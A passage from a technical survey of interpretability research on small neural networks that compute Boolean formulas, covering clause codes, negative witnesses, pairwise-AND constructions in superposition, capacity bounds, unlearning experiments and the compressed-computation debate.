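(x₃ ∧ x₁₁) ∨ (x₉ ∧ x₁₃) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₆) ∨ (x₀ ∧ x₄) ∨ (x₅ ∧ x₁₂) ∨ (x₇ ∧ x₁₅) ∨ (x₈ ∧ x₁₀) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₁₄),

which they had chosen at random from the formulas that put each variable in exactly one pair. The network saw 30,000 inputs, half of them true, over 2,000 passes.

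The raw weight matrix looked like noise. When they put the two columns of each clause side by side, many neighbouring entries matched, but not all. The pattern became clear once they kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In every one of these neurons, the two variables of a clause had almost identical weights. The neurons where both weights were positive form the clause's code, and Adler and colleagues list three of the eight codes:

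| Clause | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| x₃ ∧ x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ ∧ x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ ∧ x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

All of these neurons had clearly negative biases, as the hand-built version requires. The variables x₃ and x₁₁ shared six coding neurons, while x₃ and x₄, which belong to different clauses, shared only neurons 0 and 4.

No single neuron identifies a clause. Neuron 4 has positive weights on the eight variables in four clauses. Those variables form 28 pairs, only four of which are clauses. The neuron responds similarly when x₃ and x₁₁ are true, which makes the formula true, and when x₃ and x₄ are true, which doesn't.

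With 16 neurons for eight clauses, the network could have used a separate neuron for each clause instead of overlapping codes. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is more likely to settle on an overlapping code because there are so many more of them, and that it then can't leave. This is a hypothesis they would like to see proved. If it is right, overlap in a trained network doesn't by itself show that the network has run out of space.

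### A direction that reads the clause

Adler and colleagues describe codes as sets of neurons, but a code is easy to turn into a direction. We can idealise the network by setting every weight inside a code to 1, every other weight to 0 and every bias to −1, and by ignoring the neurons with negative output weights. When x₃ and x₁₁ are the only true variables, the six neurons of their code have activation 1 and the rest have activation 0. This vector of activations is the direction of the clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁.

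The obvious way to read the clause is to add up the same six neurons. This gives 6 for x₃ and x₁₁ alone and 2 for x₃ and x₄ alone. But it also gives 6 when x₃, x₅ and x₁₂ are true, because x₅ ∧ x₁₂ shares three neurons with the code and x₃ raises each of them from 1 to 2. A better reading subtracts neurons 8, 9 and 14, which belong to the other two codes in the table but not to this one:

| True variables | Sum over the code | After subtracting 8, 9 and 14 |
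|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁₁ | 6 | 6 |
| x₃, x₄ | 2 | 2 |
| x₉, x₁₃ | 2 | 0 |
| x₅, x₁₂ | 3 | 1 |
| x₃, x₅, x₁₂ | 6 | 4 |
| x₃, x₅, x₁₂, x₉, x₁₃ | 10 | 5 |
| all six of x₃, x₁₁, x₅, x₁₂, x₉, x₁₃ | 16 | 11 |

With a cut-off of 5.5, the second reading is correct for all 64 combinations of the six variables in the three clauses when the other ten variables are false. A linear probe fitted to this layer should give a similar reading, but with weights that differ from the clause's direction, because the directions of different clauses are far from perpendicular. The cosine between the directions of x₃ ∧ x₁₁ and x₅ ∧ x₁₂ is 0.55, whereas it would be 0 if they were perpendicular.

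The idealised layer also has a direction for x₃ ∧ x₄, which the formula doesn't contain. Using the interaction defined in the section on baselines, x₃ and x₁₁ interact on six neurons and x₃ and x₄ on two, so the direction for x₃ ∧ x₄ is about √(2/6) ≈ 0.58 times as long as the one for x₃ ∧ x₁₁. Whether a layer "has a direction" for a conjunction is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a probe for x₃ ∧ x₁₁ is most informative when compared with probes for pairs like x₃ ∧ x₄.

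Because the codes overlap, switching off the six neurons that code for x₃ ∧ x₁₁ would remove that clause, but also half of the code for x₉ ∧ x₁₃ and three fifths of the code for x₅ ∧ x₁₂. To delete only x₃ ∧ x₁₁, a researcher has to subtract its direction from the activation instead. Adler and colleagues ran neither probes nor interventions of this kind, so everything in this subsection is an inference from the published codes.

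### Neurons that count against a true answer

Because codes overlap, inputs that make the formula false still produce some positive signal. Neurons with negative output weights offset this signal. Adler and colleagues call them negative witnesses, since their activity is evidence that the formula is false, and call neurons with positive output weights positive witnesses.

In a negative witness, the two variables of a clause tend to have weights of opposite sign. Neuron 3, for example, has a positive weight on x₃ and a negative weight on x₁₁. When both variables are true, the weights largely cancel and the neuron stays close to zero. The neuron also has a positive weight on x₄. When x₃ and x₄ are true, the two weights add up, the neuron fires, and the output neuron subtracts the result, which offsets the false signal from neurons 0 and 4.

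A neuron with weights of 1 on x₃ and −1 on x₁₁ fires when x₃ is true and x₁₁ is false. A second neuron with the signs reversed fires in the opposite case, and together the two compute x₃ ⊕ x₁₁. Adler and colleagues describe the negative witnesses as "essentially computing an XOR". The network's output therefore depends on XORs, even though the formula it was trained on contains none. Probing only for the parts of the written formula would miss half of the mechanism.

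The share of negative witnesses in a network depends on the training data. With equal numbers of true and false examples, about half of the hidden neurons had negative output weights. When 90% of the examples were true, very few did. Adler and colleagues point out that true examples never lower an output weight and false examples never raise one, but they haven't fully worked out the relationship.

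### Recovering the formula from the weights

If the columns of a clause match this closely, it should be possible to work backwards from the weights to the formula. Adler and colleagues used a very simple method:

1. Take the absolute value of every first-layer weight.
2. For each column, find the other column with which it correlates most strongly.
3. Conclude that the two variables form a clause.

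The method needs absolute values because partners have equal weights in the positive witnesses and opposite weights in the negative ones. Ignoring the signs lets both kinds of neuron count in favour of the match. The method treats each column separately, so its answers can be inconsistent. For example, it might match column 3 to column 11 but match column 11 to some other column.

Tests of the method covered networks of several sizes and training sets of several sizes, with ten random formulas for each combination. With enough training data, the method almost always recovered the whole formula. This would be hard to do by luck, because there are 2,027,025 ways to divide 16 variables into pairs, and a random guess about one variable's partner is right one time in 15. The method began to work at about the amount of training data the network needed to become accurate on new inputs, so the matching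 columns seem to accompany learning the formula rather than training as such.

The method assumes the researcher already knows that the formula is an OR of pairs and needs only to find the pairs. Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the weights, which would help identify the operation. A network for an OR of XORs could use the weights 1 and −1 on each pair, and its columns would match just as well without the signs. The correlation therefore shows which variables the network groups together, but not how it combines them. The evidence for AND is that the positive witnesses have negative biases and weights of the same sign.

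*Compressed Computation* found a different result in networks trained to output every pairwise AND at once. Each neuron's weights took only two values, with no discernible pattern in which variables got which value. This fits Adler and colleagues' account, since giving two variables the same code would not help a network that must output the AND of every pair.

### What a probe for one variable would find

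If columns 3 and 11 are identical in the positive witnesses, those neurons depend on x₃ and x₁₁ only through their sum, so when exactly one of the two is true, the activation is the same whichever one it is. This is also an inference, since nobody seems to have published the test.

Suppose x₃ and x₁₁ are independent and each is true half of the time. A probe for x₃ that reads only the positive witnesses can be right when the two variables match, but has to guess when they differ, which is half of the time. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 75%, even if the probe is non-linear. The clause x₃ ∧ x₁₁ remains readable. Finding a readable clause alongside a only partly readable x₃ would be unusually informative, because neither a copying layer nor a wide random one would produce that result.

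The negative witnesses bring the variable back. With the other variables false,

x₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁₁),

because x₃ is true either together with x₁₁ or without it. The first term is a positive witness and the second a negative one. A probe on the whole hidden layer could therefore decode x₃ by adding the two, even though the output neuron subtracts the second from the first. If this account is correct, a probe for x₃ should lose much of its accuracy when the researcher restricts it to the positive witnesses, while a probe for the clause should lose little.

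The learned columns are only nearly identical, which could spoil the test. If x₃ has a weight of 1.00 and x₁₁ a weight of 0.98 on some neuron, an unpenalised probe can amplify the difference of 0.02 and recover the variable. A ridge penalty, as in Emneby and colleagues' experiments, would discourage this.

### Adding clauses until the network fails

Because the network with eight clauses is only one example, Adler and colleagues also counted codes across many networks. All had 32 inputs and a hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each formula was an OR of four-variable clauses without negations. The formulas had 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 42, 56 or 64 clauses, and for each number of clauses they averaged over ten random formulas.

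The training inputs were deliberately difficult. Each true input has all four variables of a chosen clause set to true, plus up to two more. Each false input has only three of a chosen clause's variables set to true, plus enough others to bring the total to between four and six, the same range as for true inputs. The number of true variables is therefore of little use for predicting the answer. If each variable is in the same number of clauses and the number of true variables has the same distribution in true and false inputs, then by symmetry each variable is also equally common in both, and a least-squares fit on the variables alone cannot tell them apart. A network that does well on such inputs must be combining variables.

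With four variables per clause, Adler and colleagues recorded only the signs of a clause's four weights in each neuron. They expected the code in positive witnesses to be the all-positive pattern. For comparison, they generated random matrices with the same number of positive witnesses and the same overall balance of signs as the trained networks. The table shows how often each pattern would occur if signs were random and evenly split, and what happened in the trained networks.

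| Signs of the four weights | Random, even signs | In positive witnesses | In negative witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive | 1/16 | Far above random with few clauses, still above it at 64 | Below random |
| All negative | 1/16 | Above random until about 30 clauses | Below random |
| Three positive, one negative | 4/16 | Below random at first, later slightly above | Below random |
| One positive, three negative | 4/16 | Below random at first, later slightly above | The strongest pattern with few clauses |
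| Two of each | 6/16 | Below random throughout | The strongest pattern with many clauses |

In networks with 64 hidden neurons trained on formulas with four clauses, each clause had an average of 14 all-positive patterns among the roughly 32 neurons that were positive witnesses. Random signs, equally likely to be positive or negative, would give about two. This is the best evidence that training produces the codes, and that they are not just patterns that a thorough search would find in any matrix.

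The all-negative patterns are also useful, because a neuron with equal positive weights on every variable would only count how many are true. It would respond equally to four true variables from one clause and four from different clauses. If its weights are positive for some clauses and negative for others, the contributions from a mixed set of true variables partly cancel.

For the negative witnesses, Adler and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1. When all four variables are true, the sum is 0 and the neuron does not fire. If one of the variables with a negative weight is false, the sum is 1 and the neuron fires, which correctly counts against a true answer. But if the variable with the weight of 2 is false, the sum is −2 and the neuron does not fire. One such neuron detects three of the four cases in which exactly one variable in the clause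 is false, and a second, with the positive weight on a different variable, would cover the fourth.

Networks began to make errors on the training data when the number of clauses reached about the number of hidden neurons. At about the same point, the average number of all-positive patterns per clause fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. The error also rose with the number of clauses that had no all-positive pattern, although the networks tolerated a few. Adler and colleagues conclude that the network has no "Plan B" once it can no longer fit in enough codes. Overlap between codes didn't appear to cause the failures.

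The number of patterns per clause and the error rate both depend on how many clauses each neuron has to handle, so they could change together without one causing the other. A direct test would be to destroy the code for one clause in a trained network and check whether the network then fails only on that clause.

### How many codes fit

Adler and colleagues explain the limit with a calculation in which j is the number of hidden neurons, ℓ the number of input variables, k the number of clauses and ρ the share of neurons that are positive witnesses.

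- There are jρ positive witnesses, each with ℓ weights.
- About half of those weights are positive, which makes jρℓ/2 positive weights in total.
- An all-positive pattern takes up four of them, so there is room for about jρℓ/8 patterns.
- Dividing by k clauses gives jρℓ/(8k) patterns per clause.

Since ρ is close to 1/2, this comes to

jℓ/(16k).

For j = ℓ = k = 32, the estimate is 1,024/512 = 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly two all-positive patterns per clause. With fewer clauses, the networks had fewer patterns than estimated, presumably because fewer were enough. For example, with 64 neurons and four clauses, the estimate would allow a pattern in each of the roughly 32 positive witnesses, but the networks used 14.

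The estimate also accounts for where errors begin. With ℓ = 32 it simplifies to 2j/k, which equals 2 when the number of clauses equals the number of neurons. On this account, errors begin at that point only because the networks have 32 inputs. A good test of the theory would be to use 64 inputs, where the same reasoning would put the first errors at about twice as many clauses as neurons. The existing support is weaker for the largest network, which has 64 neurons, than for the other two, because its predicted threshold of 64 clauses is the last value in the series.

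However, the estimate is only an approximate limit, because it assumes that two patterns rarely use the same positive weight. With 32 variables and 32 clauses of four variables, each variable belongs to four clauses on average. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that clauses of size two overlap more, and that networks can learn many more of them than the estimate suggests.

Comparing the estimate with chance makes the problem clearer. If signs are random and evenly split, each clause has an average of (j/2) × (1/16) = j/32 all-positive patterns, regardless of the number of clauses. At 64 clauses the estimate is also j/32, and with more clauses it would fall below the random average. But in another series, which kept 64 clauses and increased the size of the hidden layer, Adler and colleagues counted about twice as many all-positive patterns as in random matrices for the smallest networks, and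 almost 1.7 times as many for much larger ones. If the signs were close to evenly split there too, these networks far exceeded the estimate.

That series was meant to explain a scaling law, the regular way in which a network's error falls as its size increases. The error did fall as the codes became more frequent. *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, a conference version of the work, claims that the method can "exactly quantify and explain" how a network's size limits what it can compute, but given the overlap, the method does so only approximately.

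### How the codes form during training

Adler and colleagues also followed networks with 32 hidden neurons and four clauses through 20 passes over the data, averaging over ten runs. They divided each of the first three passes into five parts because much of the change happens early.

The weights start out random, so the most common pattern has two positive and two negative signs. If positive and negative signs were equally likely, each clause would have about six of these patterns among 16 positive witnesses, and only one all-positive pattern. During training, all-positive patterns become more common among the positive witnesses, and patterns with one positive and three negative signs become more common among the negative witnesses. The error falls as the number of all-positive patterns grows.

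The networks built these features gradually, driven only by the error on the final answer. The theory in the previous section couldn't predict which intermediate features a fully connected network would build, and these networks ended up grouping the variables of each clause. But the true inputs were built around complete clauses and the false inputs around clauses with one variable missing, so the sampling emphasised the clauses of one particular way of writing the OR-of-AND formula. Adler and colleagues found that the choice of inputs considerably changes the number of patterns, though not the general trends. A network trained on uniform inputs might divide the same truth table differently.

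### Negated variables and ANDs of ORs

Adler and colleagues also examined clauses with three plain variables and one negated variable. For the clause a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ ¬d, a suitable neuron is

ReLU(a + b + c − d − 2),

which outputs 1 when a, b and c are true and d is false, and 0 for the other 15 combinations. The code for such a clause should therefore have three positive signs and one negative sign, with the negative sign on the negated variable.

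Classifying weights by sign can confuse two kinds of clause. When a layer has to encode many clauses without negations, the pattern of three positive signs and one negative sign becomes slightly more common than chance. Adler and colleagues interpret this pattern as an approximation to the full code that is easier to fit in than the all-positive pattern. The negative weight can also replace the negative bias, which would explain why fewer positive witnesses had negative biases once formulas reached about 15 to 20 clauses. The same four signs could therefore belong to a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ ¬d or to an imperfect code for a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ d. To tell which, a researcher would need to know the sizes of the weights or check across several neurons whether the negative sign always falls on the same variable.

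A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs, needs no new kind of code. It is false exactly when all the variables in at least one of its ORs are false. For (a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ d), the neurons

ReLU(1 − a − c) and ReLU(1 − b − d)

detect the two ways of failing. If both have negative weights to the output and the output neuron has a positive bias, the network computes the formula. In terms of signs, the variables of an OR again have matching weights, but these are now negative, and the neurons that detect complete groups are the negative witnesses.

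This derivation shows what a network can do, but training might find something else. The inputs would also have to change, because an AND of eight ORs over separate pairs is true only if at least eight variables are true. It would always be false on the inputs Adler and colleagues used for their first example, which had two to six true variables. For (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d), a network could use codes for the two ANDs or for the four ORs of the equivalent AND of ORs, and an experiment that mixed the two kinds of inputs could show which it learns.

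### Codes that outlast the behaviour

There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments. The closest follow-up, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), shares two authors with the original. In it, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues trained new networks on formulas with four to eight clauses of four to eight variables each. They again found positive witnesses with codes for the clauses and negative witnesses that suppress false signals.

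They studied unlearning, which means trying to remove one piece of knowledge from a trained network without damaging the rest. The piece of knowledge was a clause, and they tried three methods of removing it. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network to do better on the clause, then changes the original's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the clause. They tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the target clause at all but still recognised the others.

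They used cosine distance (0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones) to measure how far the weights had moved from the original code. They then trained the networks further on examples of only the other clauses, and checked whether the networks again recognised at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied the erased clause.

| Method | Distance in positive witnesses | Distance in negative witnesses | Runs that recovered the clause |
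|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 0% |

These figures are for formulas in which no variable appears in more than one clause. When clauses shared variables, recovery was more common, at 83% for gradient ascent, 100% for task vectors and 6% for distillation.

The first two methods left the code almost unchanged, although the network no longer recognised the clause. This can happen because cosine distance ignores changes in the length of a weight vector, and small changes in weights or biases can move a signal below the output's cut-off. Kodama and colleagues also found that further training moved the weights mostly back along the path they had taken during unlearning. For task vectors, at least 91% of the change, on average, was parallel to that path in every setting they report, which is evidence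 against random drift. For gradient ascent, the share was less consistent and fell as low as 71%.

This seriously limits what can be concluded from reading formulas from weights. A network can have an intact sign pattern for a clause and still fail on that clause, so finding a code doesn't establish that the network uses it. Inferring from a missing pattern that the network fails on the clause is safer but not always correct, since Adler and colleagues' networks handled a few clauses that had no all-positive pattern. Codes read from weights therefore need to be tested by intervention, as do directions found by probes.

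### Beyond one hidden layer

Only the first weight matrix has columns that correspond to known variables. In a network with a second hidden layer, the columns of the second weight matrix correspond to first-layer neurons, each of which may serve several clauses, as neuron 4 does. These columns can't be sorted by clause, because a neuron that serves four clauses has no single place in the order. Instead, one would have to translate each code into a direction, as above, and then check how strongly each second-layer neuron responds to it.

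Adler and colleagues fully interpreted only networks with one hidden layer, including one for a simple one-dimensional vision task. Kodama and colleagues describe the framework as designed for such networks and leave larger models to future work. For a nested formula such as ((a ∧ b) ∨ c) ∧ d, the codes could show whether the first layer computes a ∧ b. Nobody seems to have used this method to find out whether a later layer gives (a ∧ b) ∨ c its own code.

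## Networks asked for every pairwise conjunction

The networks in the previous section had to find a few clauses among many possible pairs, and they gave the variables of each clause matching weights. Matching weights don't help a network that has to compute every pair. Hänni, Mendel and two colleagues defined this harder task in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* and called it universal-AND. The network receives m variables, at most s of which are true at once, and a linear readout of one hidden layer has to give all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs, or 4,950 for 100 variables.

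Each reading must be within a margin ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. A layer that only copies the variables already allows the reading (a + b)/2 − 1/4, which is never off by more than 1/4. Copying the variables is therefore enough unless ε is at most 1/4 or the layer has fewer neurons than variables.

Hänni and colleagues require readings to have small errors, rather than just fall on the right side of a cut-off, because later layers build on them. They prove that two features can each be linearly separable while no further layer of ReLU neurons makes their AND linearly separable, since some activations may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. If the readings are accurate to within a small ε, two more neurons are enough to combine them. A network that computes a nested formula such as (a ∧ b) ∧ c layer by layer needs this accuracy.

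### Sparse random connections

The obvious solution gives each AND its own neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1). Hänni and colleagues need far fewer neurons when m is very large, because each of their neurons serves many pairs:

1. For each neuron and each variable, connect the two with a weight of 1 with a small probability p, and leave them unconnected otherwise.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it stays off until at least two of its variables are true.
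3. To read a ∧ b, average the outputs of all neurons connected to both a and b.

With 100 variables, 1,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron is connected to about ten variables, and so to about 45 pairs. Each pair shares about ten neurons. If exactly three variables are true, the average readings of a ∧ b are as follows.

| True variables among a and b | Other true variables | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
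| both | 1 | 1.1 |
| one | 2 | 0.2 |
| neither | 3 | 0.03 |

When a and b are both true, all ten shared neurons output at least 1. One in ten is also connected to the third true variable and outputs 2, which raises the average to 1.1. When only a is true, a shared neuron fires if it is connected to one of the other two true variables, which produces a false signal of 0.2. When neither is true, a shared neuron fires only if it is connected to at least two of the three true variables, which is rare.

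Individual readings vary around these averages because each pair has only about ten neurons. In the middle row, the reading for a particular pair and input typically differs from 0.2 by about 0.13. Averaging over more neurons would reduce this variation, but raising p to give each pair more shared neurons also increases the interference.

Hänni and colleagues balance the two effects by setting p to log² m/√d for a layer of d neurons. Each pair then shares about log⁴ m neurons, however wide the layer is. The error is at most on the order of s² log² m/√d when one variable of the pair is true, and s³ log⁴ m/d when neither is. For a fixed s, a width on the order of log⁸ m/ε² is therefore enough. This width grows more slowly than any power of m, even though the number of ANDs grows like m².

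However, the theorem describes how layer size grows with m, and it doesn't guarantee that fewer neurons are needed at the sizes used in experiments. For m = 100, log⁸ m is about 200,000 with natural logarithms, before dividing by ε², while using one neuron per AND takes only 4,950 neurons and makes no errors. The theorem's constants are unspecified. The example above suggests that smaller layers can work tolerably well, but the proof doesn't cover them.

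### Compressed inputs and larger formulas

In a deep network, the m variables may themselves be in superposition, so the layer has to read them from overlapping directions before combining them. Hänni and colleagues build this step into the first weight matrix. Each neuron then also receives a small contribution from every other variable, and the required width rises to about √m, ignoring logarithms.

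The same construction works for an AND of n variables, with a bias of 1 − n and denser connections. It also extends to other formulas, because we can write any formula as a weighted sum of ANDs, as in (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d) = ab + cd − abcd. So one layer that makes all short ANDs readable also makes every part of every small formula readable. Finding a ∧ b, c ∧ d and the whole formula in the same layer is therefore no evidence that the network computed the parts before combining them.

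With this shortcut, the width grows exponentially with the formula's depth, so deeply nested formulas need very wide networks. A network can instead compute one level at a time, but then errors from each level feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues handle this by alternating AND layers with layers that only reduce errors. Their network can compute a deep circuit with m values at each level using a width of about m^(2/3) s², if at most s values are true at any level.

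### Limits on computing, storing and reading

Other theorems give quite different numbers for a similar-sounding problem. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a network that computes m′ chosen ANDs and passes them to the next layer in a prescribed order. The inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. They prove that this takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, and construct a network with about √m′ log m′. For 4,950 ANDs, these are roughly 200 and 600 neurons, ignoring constant factors.

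The lower bound comes from counting the lists of ANDs that one architecture must be able to compute. The network's weights must determine which list it computes. The 4,950 pairs of 100 variables can be put in 4,950! different orders, and specifying one order takes about 54,000 bits. If each weight stores a fixed number of bits and the weight matrices are square, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of bits needed to specify the list.

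For all pairs, m′ is about m²/2, so this bound grows slightly faster than m, while Hänni and colleagues need only a power of log m. The results don't conflict, because the universal-AND result excludes the readout weights from its count. Each AND has its own readout, with a separate weight for every neuron. These weights determine which output corresponds to which AND, so the hidden layer can stay the same whatever the order of the outputs. Adler and Shavit note that a layer whose inputs and outputs are not in superposition can beat their bound.

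They also explain why the feature channel codes of the previous section don't suit this task. A separate code for each AND works well when each variable appears in few ANDs, but here each appears in 99. Giving each variable one random code and using its overlaps with the other variables' codes then works better. The sparse construction does this, since a variable's code is the set of neurons connected to it.

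The bounds of Garg and colleagues, described in the first section, assume that the activation is already a sum of feature directions, so they cover how a layer stores features but not how it would compute them. The lower bound also holds when the features are true or false and the probe only has to classify them. Adding a ReLU and an offset to the probe makes little difference.

To apply the theorem to universal-AND, we have to count true ANDs, not true variables. If s variables are true, s(s − 1)/2 ANDs are true, which is 3 for three variables and 45 for ten. With 4,950 features and errors below 1/2, the calculation by Garg and colleagues requires about 1,200 dimensions when three ANDs are true and about 276,000 when 45 are. Fewer dimensions may be enough, because the theorem allows for every combination of features, but true ANDs come only in certain combinations. For instance, if a ∧ b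 and b ∧ c are true, so is a ∧ c.

| Task | Neurons or dimensions, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| Make all pairwise ANDs of m plain variables readable | log⁸ m/ε² is enough |
| The same, with the variables in superposition | √m/ε² is enough, ignoring logarithms |
| Compute m′ chosen ANDs in a fixed order, with everything in superposition | √(m′ log m′) needed, √m′ log m′ enough |
| Store m features, k active at once, and read them linearly | (k²/log k) log(m/k) needed, k² log m enough |

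### What training finds

Adam Newgas trained networks on universal-AND in *Compressed Computation*, the source of the four-neuron example in the section on baselines. His standard network had 1,000 hidden neurons and 100 variables, exactly three of which were true on each input. The readout listed each pair in both orders and included 100 unused entries, so it had 10,000 outputs and ten million weights. With that many weights, only the number of neurons was limited.

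The network didn't learn the sparse construction. Each neuron's weights took only two values, with no visible pattern to which variables got each value. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the variables and −0.25 for the rest, so a neuron's average weight is close to zero. Every neuron therefore responds to every variable, whereas in the sparse construction it would ignore most of them. Newgas found much the same design in layers of 20 to 10,000 neurons. Even the layers with more than 4,950 neurons didn't assign one neuron to each AND.

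For any two variables a and b, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both variables, B1 only on a, B2 only on b, and C on neither. Let each letter also stand for the average output of its class. With the typical weights, a bias of 0.05 and all other variables false,

a ∧ b = 4(A + C − B1 − B2).

This is the combination from the section on baselines, in which the four classes cancel unless both variables are true.

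If three quarters of the weights are positive, a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 562 neurons in class A, 188 each in B1 and B2, and 62 in C. The formula uses class averages, so each C neuron needs about nine times the readout weight of an A neuron. After training, C neurons did have larger readout weights.

The cancellation still works on average when other variables are true. If b is false, a neuron's weight on b has no effect. A and B1 neurons then respond alike on average, and so do B2 and C neurons, so the formula gives zero on average however many other variables are true. False ANDs therefore give readings centred on zero, whereas the sparse example above gave 0.2 when one variable of the pair was true. If a and b are both true along with a third variable, the average of class A rises from 0.25 to 0.2625 and the others stay at zero, which gives a reading of 1.05.

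Individual readings are still noisy, because each class has a limited number of neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise is on the order of s²/d in the dense design and s/(√d log² m) in the sparse one. The dense design would therefore be less noisy when s is below √d/log² m. For his standard network, that threshold is 1.5 with natural logarithms and 7.9 with base-10 logarithms, so we can't tell from the estimate whether three true variables are few enough. He acknowledges that the estimate relies on unproved approximations. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that he used in training, is another plausible reason for the dense design, because it favours many small weights over a few large ones.

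### A ceiling on variance explained

With 1,000 neurons, linear readouts can't reproduce all 4,950 ANDs exactly, however well the network is trained, because the hidden layer supplies at most 1,000 independent quantities. When exactly three of 100 variables are true, the ANDs vary in 4,949 independent ways. Of these, 99 depend only on the single variables and account for 4% of the total variance. The other 4,850 share the rest equally. The best possible layer of 1,000 neurons would capture the 99 and 901 of the others, which together account for 22% of the variance.

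Linear probes on such a layer therefore can't explain more than 22% of the variance on these inputs, averaged over all pairs. They can still classify well, because each AND is true on only 0.06% of inputs and its variance is so small that a typical error of 0.025 gives a squared error as large as the variance. Comparing this score with 4% for the variables alone and 22% for the best possible layer is more informative than comparing it with 100%. The ceiling applies only to the average, so a layer could represent a few selected ANDs much better.

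### Where the solution breaks down

The dense design requires that few variables be true. Newgas found that training with 100 variables began to produce worse solutions once ten of them were true, particularly in layers with no more neurons than variables. He didn't test every combination of settings, so ten is only a rough threshold for networks of this size.

In one of these solutions, the output for a ∧ b is roughly 0.4(a + b), a linear fit to the variables. Newgas's loss gives equal weight to pairs with neither, one or both variables true, which makes 0.4 the best slope for a fit with no constant term. The outputs are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.6 still classifies every AND correctly. A researcher who measured only accuracy would not notice that the network had stopped computing conjunctions.

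In the other solution, the first layer stays at its random initial weights and only the readout learns. With 50 true variables and 100 neurons, the weights no longer took two values, and class C disappeared.

### A first layer that never trains

If a readout can work with random weights, training the first layer may not be necessary. Newgas's frozen-layer test, described in the section on baselines, supports this because the readout weights followed a similar pattern. The trained two-valued weights lowered the loss, but only by a constant factor.

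The test used 10,000 neurons, about twice the number of pairs, so it doesn't show that a narrow random layer would do as well. Hänni and colleagues partly fill this gap by proving that a sufficiently wide layer with normally distributed random weights and no biases makes all pairwise ANDs readable when few variables are true. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, and the required width again grows only as a power of log m.

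Their readout for a ∧ b adds the neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign, subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result. This is the same pattern as A + C − B1 − B2. For example, take four neurons with weights of 1 or −1, one for each combination of signs. When both variables are true, the neuron with two positive weights outputs 2 and the others output 0. When only one is true, the two neurons with a positive weight on it output 1, and they cancel because the readout adds one and subtracts the other. The total is 2(a ∧ b), so the combination that Newgas's network uses is already available in a random layer.

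A random layer of this size makes ANDs readable because its neurons respond to pairs of variables, as the earlier calculation of interactions showed. The probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels doesn't explain the result. By Cover's counting theorem, a linear probe on 10,000 neurons can fit arbitrary labels for only about 20,000 inputs, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three true variables out of 100.

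### What the network learned

The trained network outputs the ANDs, so in that sense it has learned them, but its first-layer weights have no visible pattern that distinguishes one pair from another. Everything specific to a ∧ b is in one row of the readout, which training fitted to the correct values of a ∧ b. That row is effectively a linear probe, and Newgas describes the readout as a stand-in for probes or later layers. The hidden layer seems to have learned, at most, to make ANDs in general somewhat easier to read out.

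An intervention can confirm that a network uses a direction, but not that training created it. Removing the direction for a ∧ b from the hidden activation would change the output for a ∧ b, because the readout uses that direction. The same would happen in the network with the frozen first layer.

We also can't compare requested conjunctions with unrequested ones, as the section on tests recommended, because this task requires every pair. It would be better to train a network on half of the pairs and then fit probes for the other half. If the hidden layer only mixes variables in a generally useful way, probes should be about equally accurate on both halves. In the previous section's network with eight clauses, x₃ shared three times as many coding neurons with its partner x₁₁ as with x₄, which is much better evidence that training singled out particular conjunctions.

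Hänni and colleagues similarly warn that, in a language model, even a direction that explains 80% of a concept's variance may not be strong evidence that the model uses the concept, because random weights can make a concept readable even if no later layer uses it.

### The dispute over compressed computation

In a related debate about networks that compute functions of single variables rather than ANDs, researchers ask whether training ever makes a network compute more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among them. They call this computation in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-neuron network that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. They called this compressed computation and suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, because it seemed to depend less on sparse inputs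 than they expected.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the original network's apparent success to an unintended effect of its design. The network stored its inputs along slightly overlapping random directions and also passed them straight to the output, so a little of every input leaked into every output, and the neurons could lower the error by correcting the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the leaks, the network did no better than one that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the other 50. A network trained with the leaks also fell back to that level as soon as its training continued without them.

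These networks used the usual squared error, or L2 loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the direct connection to the output and used the fourth power of the error instead. This L4 loss penalises large errors much more heavily. Suppose a network can either compute half of the outputs perfectly and miss the rest by 1, or miss every output by 0.75. Ignoring half of the outputs gives a lower average L2 loss (0.50 rather than 0.56), but spreading the error gives a lower average L4 loss (0.32 rather than 0.50).

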